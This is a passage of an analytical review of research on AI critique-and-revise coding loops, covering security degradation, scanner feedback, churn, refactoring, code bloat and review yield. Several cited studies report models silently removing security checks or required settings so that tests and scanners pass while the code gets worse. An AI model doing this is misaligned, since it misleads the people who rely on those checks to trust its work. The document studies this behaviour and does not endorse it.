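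They suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. Their data don't support this, since GPT-5-Nano changed about 71,300 lines in total with the gate and 72,000 without it. If each method ran on 96 chains, the two percentages correspond to 20 chains and 12, a gap that could well be due to chance. A gate that checked only the tests had an even higher rate (22.9%), while a gate that combined tests and scanner had the same rate as no gate at all. So it is doubtful that the scanner caused the extra damage. But it clearly failed to prevent hidden damage, and its count gave no sign that anything had got worse.

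The proposed remedy, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, makes unstated requirements explicit. One agent lists the parts of the code that must stay, such as functions with "validate" in their names and any check on user input before a sensitive operation. A second agent revises the code with this list in its prompt. A third accepts the revision only if the tests pass, the scanner reports no new serious warnings, the change is within a size limit and everything on the list is still there. If it rejects the revision, a fourth agent records the reason for use in the next attempt. After too many failures, the loop keeps the last accepted version. In the `read_report` example, the list would include the check on the name, so the third agent would reject the revision that deleted it.

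With this system, hidden degradation fell to 2.1% of chains. However, it completed only 77% of the requested changes, whereas the unprotected loop completed them all, so some of the safety may come from making fewer changes. Such a list also protects only what the first agent identifies as important, and a function can remain in the file after the program has stopped calling it.

### How far to trust the numbers

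Two of the three studies started from few programs. The 400 outputs in the first come from only ten samples, and each version inherits faults from the one before it, so the outputs are far from independent. Chen and colleagues used 24 modules. The Terraform study is far larger, but it ran each configuration only once and covered a single kind of code.

A scanner may also report more faults because there is more code to scan. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in complexity was associated with 14.3% more vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues found that the amount of rewriting was only weakly correlated with degradation within each kind of request (0.07 to 0.16), but the kinds of request that led to more rewriting also led to more degradation. Growth in the code probably explains many of the faults that came with new features, since a program that gains password recovery can now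 have a fault in password recovery. But it can't explain why a function lost its bounds checks when the only request was to make it faster.

Scanners are also often wrong. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanner results with human labels for 1,080 generated samples and found that only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's were right. Some of these errors cancel out when the same program is compared before and after revision, but others don't, because a rewrite can hide an old fault from the scanner or make safe code look dangerous. Shukla and colleagues added a manual review, which makes their counts less dependent on the tools.

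None of the three studies had human programmers make the same changes. Agyekum and Santos cite earlier research on 78 vulnerabilities that bug fixes introduced at Mozilla, so part of the damage may come from changing code at all, whether a person or a model does it. The tested models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones, which may more often keep necessary checks. The exact rates are out of date, but a better model still has to infer any requirement that appears in neither the prompt nor the tests.

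### Loops that receive security findings

Results were much better when the model was asked to fix specific security findings. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) had five open models write programs for 1,404 prompts in eight languages. A scanner checked each program, and the model received the findings along with all its earlier attempts. Over three rounds, the average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with 6.0 of the 8.7 points coming in the first round. In later rounds, about 1–2% of programs went from secure to insecure.

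In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o security and style findings, placed beside the relevant lines of code, for up to ten rounds on each of 470 Python tasks. In the best setting for security, the share of insecure programs fell from 45.1% to 13.4%, while the share passing their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.6%. About 5% of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the code they would replace. But the loop kept a revision only if its overall score was no worse, and programs that failed their tests got the lowest possible score. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, most scanner loops without such a rule either made programs less correct or were not checked for correctness.

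These results seem to differ from the earlier ones because the model had a specific fault to fix, rather than a general request that put other goals first, and because many of the programs had faults to begin with. In the study by Datta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B repaired about 29% of its insecure programs in round one and made about 1% of its secure ones insecure. This raised the share of secure programs from 73% to 80%. If all its programs had been secure at the start, as in the study by Shukla and colleagues, the same rates would have lowered that share by about one percentage point.

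Both experiments probably overstate the gain, because they used the same scanner to supply the feedback and grade the result. Datta and colleagues didn't test whether the programs worked, so a model could have scored well by removing a risky feature. They also counted any answer that wasn't complete code as insecure, but asked for code without explanations only in the revision prompt. Some of the improvement in round one may therefore have come from more answers being complete code.

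Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured security independently of the scanners, using GPT-5.1 as a judge. They tested four ways of passing scanner findings to each of three models, on 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. But the share that was both working and secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. GPT-5.1 agreed with each of two human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

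The better of those two results came from FDSP, a loop that turns scanner reports into candidate fixes. It raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 66.2%, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 96.3% to 77.6%. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without any scanner, so much of the gain may come from letting a capable model revise its code. The two older Qwen2.5 models had no significant gain from any method and often broke programs when a fix required restructuring.

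The flaws a scanner misses also limit what its feedback can achieve. On a second set of tasks, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test, so a loop could have fixed every warning and still left nearly all of those programs unchanged.

False alarms did more damage. A third set of tasks required web servers to accept connections from outside their container, a setting that scanners flag as risky. FDSP changed the setting, and the share of working servers among those DeepSeek wrote fell from 65.9% to 2.4%. Attacks succeeded against 32.1% of the original servers and none of the revised ones, mainly because the attacks could no longer reach them. Another method passed on the warning while the models were still writing, with an instruction to put the task first if the two conflicted, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

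## Does repeated rewriting make code easier or harder to maintain?

Rewriting makes code easier to maintain if it simplifies a change that somebody later needs to make. When models repeatedly revise or extend code, it more often becomes longer and more tangled, though the wording of the request strongly affects this. The experiments measure size, duplication and complexity, which only approximate the time a programmer would need to understand and change the code. Research on human projects is a better place to start because it is older and follows software that people maintained for years.

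### Churn and defects in Windows

Churn is the amount of code added, changed or deleted over a period. A thousand changed lines matter much more in a program of two thousand lines than in one of a million, so relative churn divides the amount of change by the size of the program or another measure of scale. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of fixes and updates. The code had 45 million lines in 2,465 binaries (compiled program files). For each binary, they calculated eight measures of relative churn and compared them with the number of defects per thousand lines.

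| Measure of relative churn | Correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Lines added or changed ÷ all lines | 0.88 |
| Files changed ÷ all files | 0.87 |
| Lines deleted ÷ all lines | 0.80 |
| Weeks of editing ÷ all files | 0.73 |
| Lines worked on ÷ weeks of editing | 0.37 |
| Number of changes ÷ files changed | 0.29 |
| Lines added or changed ÷ lines deleted | 0.29 |
| Lines worked on ÷ number of changes | 0.26 |

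Together, the eight measures explained 81% of the variation in defect density, while the plain counts of lines, files and changes explained 5%. A model fitted to two thirds of the binaries correctly classified about 90% of the rest as fault-prone or not.

In Windows, defects correlated much more strongly with the share of the code that changed than with how often the same files changed. The number of changes per changed file is the measure most similar to the number of rounds in a revision loop, and it had one of the weakest correlations with defects.

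Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, though, because the four strongest measures all divide by the size of the binary, in lines or in files, and so does defect density. Suppose two binaries each have 500 changed lines and ten defects, but one is 1,000 lines long and the other 50,000. The smaller one has higher relative churn (50% against 1%) and higher defect density (10 defects per 1,000 lines against 0.2).

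Even a correlation free of this problem wouldn't show that churn causes defects. A service pack contains many fixes, so a binary with many faults gets many changes, and the faults cause the churn. Difficult code can also cause both churn and defects. Nagappan and Ball suggest that a binary whose files take weeks to edit may contain complex code that is hard to change correctly. New requirements also bring both new code and new faults. Churn can be a useful early warning under any of these explanations, but leaving code alone wouldn't necessarily prevent defects.

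### Refactoring by people

Refactoring is meant to preserve behaviour, so it should be safer than other changes. Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues (2012) tested this in *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, using three Java projects, Apache Ant, ArgoUML and Xerces. Their software found 15,008 possible refactorings, and two students confirmed 12,922 by hand. For each later bug fix, the researchers found the change that had last touched the repaired lines. If that change fell between the same two releases as a refactoring of the same class, they counted the refactoring as a likely source of the bug. By this standard, 15% of the refactored classes (1,616 of 10,969) later needed a fix.

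The rate was 40% for moving a method from subclasses up to their shared parent class, but this comes from only 15 classes. It was 21% across 374 classes for extracting part of a long method into a new one, which GPT-5.1 often did in the Java files. In one such extraction, a developer swapped two instructions, and ArgoUML no longer selected a newly created diagram in its list.

The rate for renaming a method was 15%, the same as the average. A new name rarely breaks a program, so most of the bugs in classes with renamed methods probably came from other edits made between the same releases. Bavota and colleagues note that their study doesn't establish causes.

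They conclude that refactored classes were, in general, no more likely than others to contain a change that led to a bug. According to their tables, though, they traced no bugs in most releases, so those releases couldn't show a difference. In 11 of the 22 releases with at least one traced bug, refactored classes were significantly more likely to contain such a change, with odds at least 3.5 times as high. But the comparison group includes classes that nobody edited, which can't contain a new bug, so even harmless refactoring would look risky.

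Refactoring also often fails to make code tidier. *Understanding the Impact of Refactoring on Smells* (Cedrim, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) examined 16,566 refactorings in 23 projects. Nearly 80% of them touched code with smells (signs of poor structure), but only 9.7% removed any, while 33.3% introduced new ones. Developers left more than 95% of the new smells in place in later commits.

Planned refactoring has a better record. In *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) studied a Microsoft team that spent several years refactoring Windows. In the Windows 7 history, the modules this team worked on had significant reductions in their dependencies on other modules and in defects after release. *On the relation of refactorings and software defect prediction* also reports fewer defects after periods with more refactoring.

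Neither result comes from a randomised experiment, and if a team starts with its worst modules, some of them will improve by chance. The Windows result still plausibly reflects a real benefit, because with fewer dependencies, a change to one module requires fewer changes elsewhere. The team could also see enough of the system to decide where reducing dependencies would help, which a model revising one file at a time can't do.

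### Twelve turns on short programs

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) measured how much code grows when models keep revising it. Four models each solved 50 data-science problems in Python and then revised every answer eleven times. Each request contained only the latest answer and an instruction, so the model never saw the problem again. Three of the instructions were vague, one asked for speed, and one asked for readability and clarity. The table shows the code's length as a multiple of the first answer's length, for the two models whose code grew most.

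| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4, after 3 revisions | Claude Sonnet 4, after 10 | GPT-OSS-20B, after 3 revisions | GPT-OSS-20B, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve it" | 14.8 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 32.7 |
| "Make it better" | 26.1 | 43.3 | 21.4 | 33.9 |
| "Refine it" | 10.7 | 44.1 | 14.3 | 21.2 |
| Speed | 2.8 | 14.8 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Readability | 6.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 11.0 |

The code of the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, grew about fivefold at most.

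Most of the growth came early. Under "make it better", Claude's code reached 44 times its original length by the fourth revision, then levelled off at between 43 and 49 times. A cap on output may have contributed to this plateau. The models could write at most 10,000 tokens (word fragments), so if a 20-line first answer grew to 880 lines, they would have about 11 tokens per line.

Longer files don't necessarily grow this much. The Java files that GPT-5.1 revised in Peitek and colleagues' study had only about 30% more lines of code after five rounds. The answer to a data-science problem may be only a few lines long, so adding some error handling and a demonstration can multiply its length.

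The readability instruction led to less growth than the vague ones. It also kept the readability scores up. GPT-OSS-20B's average rose from 8.64 to 9.10 out of 10, and Claude's ended at 7.25. But these scores came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Javaji and colleagues report no ratings by programmers. Gemini also received all twelve versions in order, and the order indicated which ones were supposed to be improvements.

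GPT-OSS-20B's final code was about eleven times as long as its first answer, yet it scored higher for readability. Each part may well have been clear, but a maintainer would have had much more to read. Gemini separately scored "pragmatism", meaning whether the solution's size suited the problem. Under the speed instruction, Claude's pragmatism score fell from 9.34 to 2.44.

Tests may not detect this kind of decline. In one plotting task, 10 of the 12 versions passed their tests while the readability score fell from 8 to 2. In general, though, correctness also declined, and pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Some of those failures probably occurred because the model wasn't shown the problem, since a model that can't see which names the tests require may remove them.

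Instead of repeatedly revising one program, a model can write several independently and keep the best. *Beyond Passing Tests* compared methods given the same number of model calls (four, eight or sixteen). Writing several programs and using a static analyser to help choose among them matched or beat self-refinement in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures that hadn't influenced the choice, such as complexity. A revision loop that received the analyser's findings reduced the number of findings further, but a model acting as judge rated its code lower for every model tested.

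### Agents that extend their own code

Real programs also have to take on new features. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 agents work on 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. Nobody asks the agent to find faults in its code, so this is extension rather than critique, but the agent has to build on its own design decisions.

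In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. If the agent writes the rules for Python directly into the main search function, it will have to rework that function twice.

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows by one with each simple branch. Each function f gets a "mass",

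mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose a program has three functions, with CCs of 4, 5 and 12 and lengths of 16, 25 and 36 lines. Their masses are 16, 25 and 72, so erosion is 72/113, or 64%. A new feature needs three more branches. If the agent adds them to the largest function, which grows to 49 lines, its mass rises to 105 and erosion to 72%. If the agent instead puts the same feature in a separate function with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 56%.

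The agents' code usually became more complex. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

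For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

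The rises per step for agents and humans aren't directly comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a human commit may correct a single line, and the human figures are medians. The patterns used to detect wasteful code also came partly from observing agents, so agents are more likely to match them. However, the density of those patterns hardly changed over the checkpoints (+0.3%), while duplication grew by 96%, so the choice of patterns can't explain why verbosity increased. Erosion also rose in about half of the human repositories, so some decline seems normal when people extend software too.

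Asking for better code helped from the start. With a prompt that listed kinds of verbosity and over-engineering to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of checkpoints at which its code passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models and prompts tested, quality still declined at about the same rate from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with the prompt above.

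Orlanski and colleagues didn't test a round of refactoring between checkpoints, where a critique-and-revise loop could be most useful. The next checkpoint would be a good test of the refactoring, because it would show whether the agent could add the next feature with fewer changes and fewer broken tests. Code may also deteriorate less with newer models, since *Beyond Passing Tests* found that maintainability improved with capability across thirteen current models.

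### Repositories after agents arrive

Field studies can show what happens when people use these tools for months, but without showing how many rounds of critique the code went through. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared the change in these repositories with the change over the same months in similar repositories that didn't adopt Cursor, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if warnings rose by 40 in the adopters and by 10 in the others, the estimated effect would be 30.

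Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and total code complexity by 42%, and both increases persisted. Coding speed, measured by the amount of code added, rose sharply at first but was no longer significantly higher after two months.

Much of the decline in quality seems to come from having more code. In a second analysis, which held the size of the codebase and the pace of work constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. (The paper's discussion gives 25%, which doesn't match its results.) Most of the extra warnings may therefore be a normal result of writing more code, but the extra complexity is harder to explain that way.

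*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeats the analysis for agents that submit whole pull requests. It separates repositories with no sign of earlier AI tools from those that already used an AI code editor.

| Change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
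| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the second group, complexity rose without a lasting increase in the amount of code added. Agents may have restructured or extended the code in ways that made it more tangled. But complexity was already significantly elevated two months before the first pull request from an agent, so something else, such as a major rewrite, may have started the increase and also led the team to try an agent. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

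The outcome also varies with how teams set up the tools. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), repositories with little or no developed configuration for AI tools had rising complexity and warnings after adoption, with little sign of recovery. In those with more developed configuration, an initial rise levelled off. Teams that write more developed configuration may also review code more carefully, so the configuration itself may not be the cause. The repositories with the most elaborate configuration still had 31% more duplicated code after adoption.

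Agents also differ from one another, so a result from one may not hold for another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared merged code from five agents with human code. Claude Code's median pull request nested code four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and for people, but it also changed many more lines. Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor usually added comments, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a person contained none.

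### What carries over from human projects

The link between churn and defects probably doesn't carry over to loops in its original form. People change code because of a bug report, a new requirement or a confusing design, and these often signal further trouble. In a loop, the model changes code because the prompt tells it to, whether the file is good or bad. Over five rounds, the shares of lines that GPT-5.1 changed in the original Java files add up to 112%. In a human project, that much rewriting would suggest a problem with the files. Here it mostly reflects the instruction, and nearly all the tests still passed.

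An edit could still break something, and this risk is easier to measure in a revision loop than it was in Windows. An experimenter can randomly assign files to zero, one or ten rounds, then compare their results on hidden tests. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the worst files received the most changes.

The risks of particular refactorings are more likely to apply to models too. Swapping two instructions while extracting a method can break the program whether a person or a model does it. Each round in which the model extracts a method is another chance to make that mistake.

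A developer may need hours to restructure a class, which discourages changes with little benefit. A model can do it in a minute, which removes much of that deterrent, but the people who maintain the code still have to read the new version. The version history also becomes less useful, because it now links each rewritten line to the revision loop instead of the change that originally explained it.

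In a human project, people usually run the software between refactorings. After ArgoUML's developers moved the shadow settings for figures into a new class, someone filed a bug report that shadows disappeared when a diagram was saved and reopened. When a revision loop starts its next round immediately, there is no time for such a report. It is also too early to tell whether the last restructuring made the next feature easier to add, because nobody has tried to add it yet.

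Clean structure may also matter less if agents do the maintenance. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) tested Claude Code on tasks in pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in complexity and in the number of static-analysis violations. Over 660 trials, the cleaner code made no difference to the pass rate, but the agent used 7–8% fewer tokens and went back to files 34% less often. This benefit is fairly modest, even though Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells static-analysis tools and has an interest in showing that clean code matters. At that rate, a clean-up that uses as many tokens as one task saves that many after about 13 or 14 further tasks. A loop that spends ten rounds on the same clean-up would need far more tasks to make up for the tokens it used.

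### Telling restructuring from churn

These two functions add Norwegian sales tax to an invoice and to a refund:

```python
def invoice_total(net, country):
    if country == "NO":
        return net * 1.25
    return net

def refund_total(net, country):
    if country == "NO":
        return net * 1.25
    return net
```

A model asked to improve readability might rewrite the first one like this, and the second in the same way:

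```python
def calculate_invoice_total(net_amount, country_code):
    is_norwegian_customer = country_code == "NO"
    if is_norwegian_customer:
        return net_amount * 1.25
    return net_amount
```

Every line is different, and some readers may prefer the new names. But if the tax rate changes, a programmer still has to find and edit two places. Because the functions were renamed, any code that calls them by their old names now has to change too. The next round could easily shorten the names again.

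A different revision puts the tax rule in one place:

```python
def add_tax(net, country):
    if country == "NO":
        return net * 1.25
    return net

def invoice_total(net, country):
    return add_tax(net, country)

def refund_total(net, country):
    return add_tax(net, country)
```

This version is one function longer, but a new rate now needs only one edit, so nobody can update the invoices and forget the refunds. The old names still work. Both revisions would count as substantial changes if we measured churn, and the original would look better if we counted lines. To see the difference, we have to make the next change to each version and count the places that need editing.

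The second revision is only an improvement if invoices and refunds should always use the same rate. Suppose the rate rises to 27% in January and a customer returns something bought in December. The refund should use the old rate while new invoices use the new one, so the shared function makes it easier to refund the wrong amount. Nothing in the original code shows which rule the business follows, so a critic that has only the code can't determine the rule, even after another ten rounds. A developer about to implement the new rate would probably ask someone at the business.

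## How much does each further review find?

A second review of the same code usually finds fewer real faults than the first, though it can still be worth doing. The number of comments may fall much less, because a reviewer who has run out of faults can still comment on style. Review yield therefore counts only real faults worth fixing, per review or per unit of effort. Researchers measured the yield of human reviewers long before language models reviewed code, and their results are a useful baseline for AI critics.

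### What people find

Most defects that human reviewers find don't affect what the program does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) analysed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. It separated functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, from "evolvability" defects, which make the code harder to understand or change.

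Two other studies used similar categories. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) sorted the findings of 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes to code under review. The table leaves out false alarms.

| Reviews | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|
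| Company, C and C++ | 77% | 23% |
| Students, Java | 85% | 15% |
| Lucent, C++ | 77% | 23% |
| Two open-source projects | 75% | 25% |

In the reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, the programmers had already tested their code, so some functional faults were gone before review. The ratio of roughly three to one therefore doesn't mean that people are bad at finding such faults. Maintainability findings can also save a lot of work later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same thing, in which adding features took 28% longer and fixing errors 36% longer in the less maintainable one.

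But many such findings are matters of taste. At Lucent, most of them were disagreements about coding style or conventions, which some reviewers always raised and others never did. A new reviewer can therefore produce a new list of comments even if the previous reviewer missed nothing important. False alarms made up another 22% of the issues raised in the Lucent meetings, and developers in the open-source projects discarded 7–35% of review comments.

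Reviewers expect to find more faults than they do. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. They also spread knowledge and kept team members aware of each other's work. When a model reviews its own code, nobody on the team learns anything unless someone reads the exchange, so the value of the review depends more on the faults it finds.

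### A second look at the same code

Porter and colleagues ran an 18-month randomised experiment at Lucent on a real product, a compiler for telephone-switch software. They assigned each piece of code to one, two or four reviewers per session, in one session or two. Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. A second session helped when each session had a single reviewer, but made no significant difference when each had two.

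In some of the two-session inspections, the author had to repair the first set of faults before the second session, much as in a critique-and-revise loop. This did not clearly increase the number of faults found, and with two reviewers per session it doubled the typical wait from about 10 working days to 20. The evidence is limited because only nine inspections followed this procedure before the researchers dropped it. The delay wouldn't matter much for a model, which can start the next review within seconds, but the lack of a clear gain in faults found still would.

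A second review looks more worthwhile in *Investigating the Cost-Effectiveness of Reinspections in Software Development* (Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger, 2001), in which 31 student teams inspected a requirements document twice. The second inspection had significantly lower benefits than the first, but for most teams its benefits still exceeded its costs, even under conservative assumptions. *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000) appears to describe the same experiment and specifies that the second inspection took place after the known defects had been removed. The result depended on how many major defects the document contained, and it may not carry over to code.

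A further review can also check the previous round's repairs. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied fixes for bugs that had reached users of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and also affected users. For concurrency bugs, which involve operations that run at the same time, the share was 39%.

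Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the wrong fixes. They may have written a similar share of the correct fixes, so this doesn't prove that newcomers make more mistakes. If unfamiliarity does matter, a loop without memory is at a disadvantage, because the model starts every round unfamiliar with the code.

Wrong fixes alone can't keep a review loop making many changes for long. Suppose the first review finds 20 faults, one fix in five is wrong, and each later review catches all the wrong fixes from the round before. The second round then repairs four faults and the third about one, for a total of about 25 fixes over all rounds. If a loop is still making many changes in round ten, there must be another cause, such as faults missed earlier, false alarms or matters of taste.

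### Estimating what is left

Whether to review again depends partly on how many faults remain. This number can be estimated from how many of the same faults different reviewers find, a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many in the next catch are marked.

If one reviewer finds n<sub>1</sub> faults, another finds n<sub>2</sub>, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

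N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and a second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so we assume that reviewer finds about half of all faults. If 10 is half, there are 20 in total. Together the two have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves 4 still to be found.

This estimate only works if the two reviewers' chances of finding a given fault are independent. If they share blind spots, and one finds 12 faults and the other 10, with 9 in common, the estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. They have found 13 between them, so almost nothing seems to be left, even if the code contains 20 faults and both reviewers missed the same seven.

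The estimate can also be too high. Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of fault will find few of the same ones, which raises the estimate, and if they find none in common the formula divides by zero. At Lucent, reviewers often found completely different sets of defects, so Porter and colleagues decided against using the method. False alarms also raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the first example also reported four false alarms, none of them shared, the estimate would rise from 20 to 37.

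Repeated reviews by one model are a particularly bad case. Suppose a program has 20 faults and the model can recognise only 12 of them. Each pass finds a random 75% of those 12. The table shows the averages for separate reviews of the same program, with no repairs between them. The estimate uses the first two passes.

| Pass | New faults found | Found so far | Estimated to be left | Actually left |
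|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | no estimate yet | 11 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 11.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 11.81 | 0.19 | 8.19 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 11.95 | 0.05 | 8.05 |

The first two passes find 9 faults each and have 6.75 in common, so the formula gives 9 × 9 / 6.75 = 12. This is the number of faults the model can recognise, and the eight it can't recognise don't affect the estimate. By the fourth pass the review looks complete, but those eight, 40% of all the faults, are still there, and further passes wouldn't find them.

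A second model helps only if it misses different errors from the first. This difference probably explains why two models together caught more of the planted errors than one model did in two reviews.

An ordinary loop doesn't produce the data for such an estimate, because it repairs the faults found in one review before the next review can find them too. To measure the overlap between two reviews, we would have to run both on the same version of the code, without showing either reviewer the other's comments, and remove false alarms before counting.

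### What AI reviewers deliver

The most favourable figures come from Anthropic, which sells an AI reviewer. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a commercial version of the multi-agent review that the company runs on its own code. After Anthropic introduced this system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

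The rise from 16% to 54% measures how many pull requests get comments, not how many faults the reviews remove. The 1% is hard to interpret without knowing how many findings the engineers assessed. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's documentation, describes optional buttons for rating each comment useful or wrong. If the figure comes from those ratings, a false alarm that an engineer ignored wouldn't count as incorrect.

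Large pull requests get more findings than small ones, but fewer per changed line. Those with more than 1,000 changed lines had 7.5 findings on average, and those with fewer than 50 had 0.5. That is at most 7.5 findings per thousand changed lines for the large ones and at least 10 for the small ones. One possible reason for the higher rate in small pull requests is that the tool also reports old bugs in the surrounding code, which a small change can expose just as well as a large one.

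Each review costs $15–25 on average. If the tool runs after every push, ten rounds would cost $150–250, and the cost per real fault would rise each time a round found fewer real faults than the last.

Independent studies have measured how often developers act on AI comments in open-source projects. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 review tools, most of which used now-old OpenAI models. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, up to November 2025. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three agents.

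| Study | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A valid comment led to a code change | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% | Not measured |

The agents in the last row may be better than the older tools, but much of the gap probably comes from how success is defined. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, and an unresolved comment may still have led to a fix. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In another 112, the developers explained that the design was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong. These discussions aren't typical,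 since more than 90% of the unresolved comments received no reply.

The agents also differed in what they commented on. Functional defects accounted for 88% of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex, almost the reverse of the human pattern. Copilot's resolved comments were more mixed, with alternative solutions and documentation both more common than functional defects. A language model sorted the comments, and its labels agreed well, though not perfectly, with human labels. The agents reviewed different pull requests, but such a large contrast suggests that the mix of comments depends heavily on how the makers set up their tools, so the mix is a poor guide to what is wrong with the code.

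### Accepted comments and removed faults

An accepted comment removes a fault only if the fault was real and the repair works without breaking anything else. The rates above don't measure whether these conditions were met. A developer who accepts a false alarm raises the acceptance rate and may damage the program. A correct comment still counts as accepted if the fix is wrong, as roughly one in five fixes were in the operating systems.

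Even useful suggestions may make code larger and more complex. Zhong and colleagues measured code before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions and found that those from AI agents were followed by significantly larger increases in size and complexity than those from people. Some of the extra code may be necessary, such as an input check that was missing. But a loop that accepts such suggestions round after round could produce the growth seen in the experiments on maintainability.

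In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 89% said they check whether AI comments are valid. People who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty with the volume of reviews, but this doesn't show that the tools fail to help, because teams with too much to review may be more likely to adopt them. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Understanding a change less well makes it harder to judge a comment about it.

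Approval of the whole pull request doesn't guarantee correct code either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of a later, verified fix were 1.62 times as high for merged pull requests by agents as for those by people.

### More requests for changes

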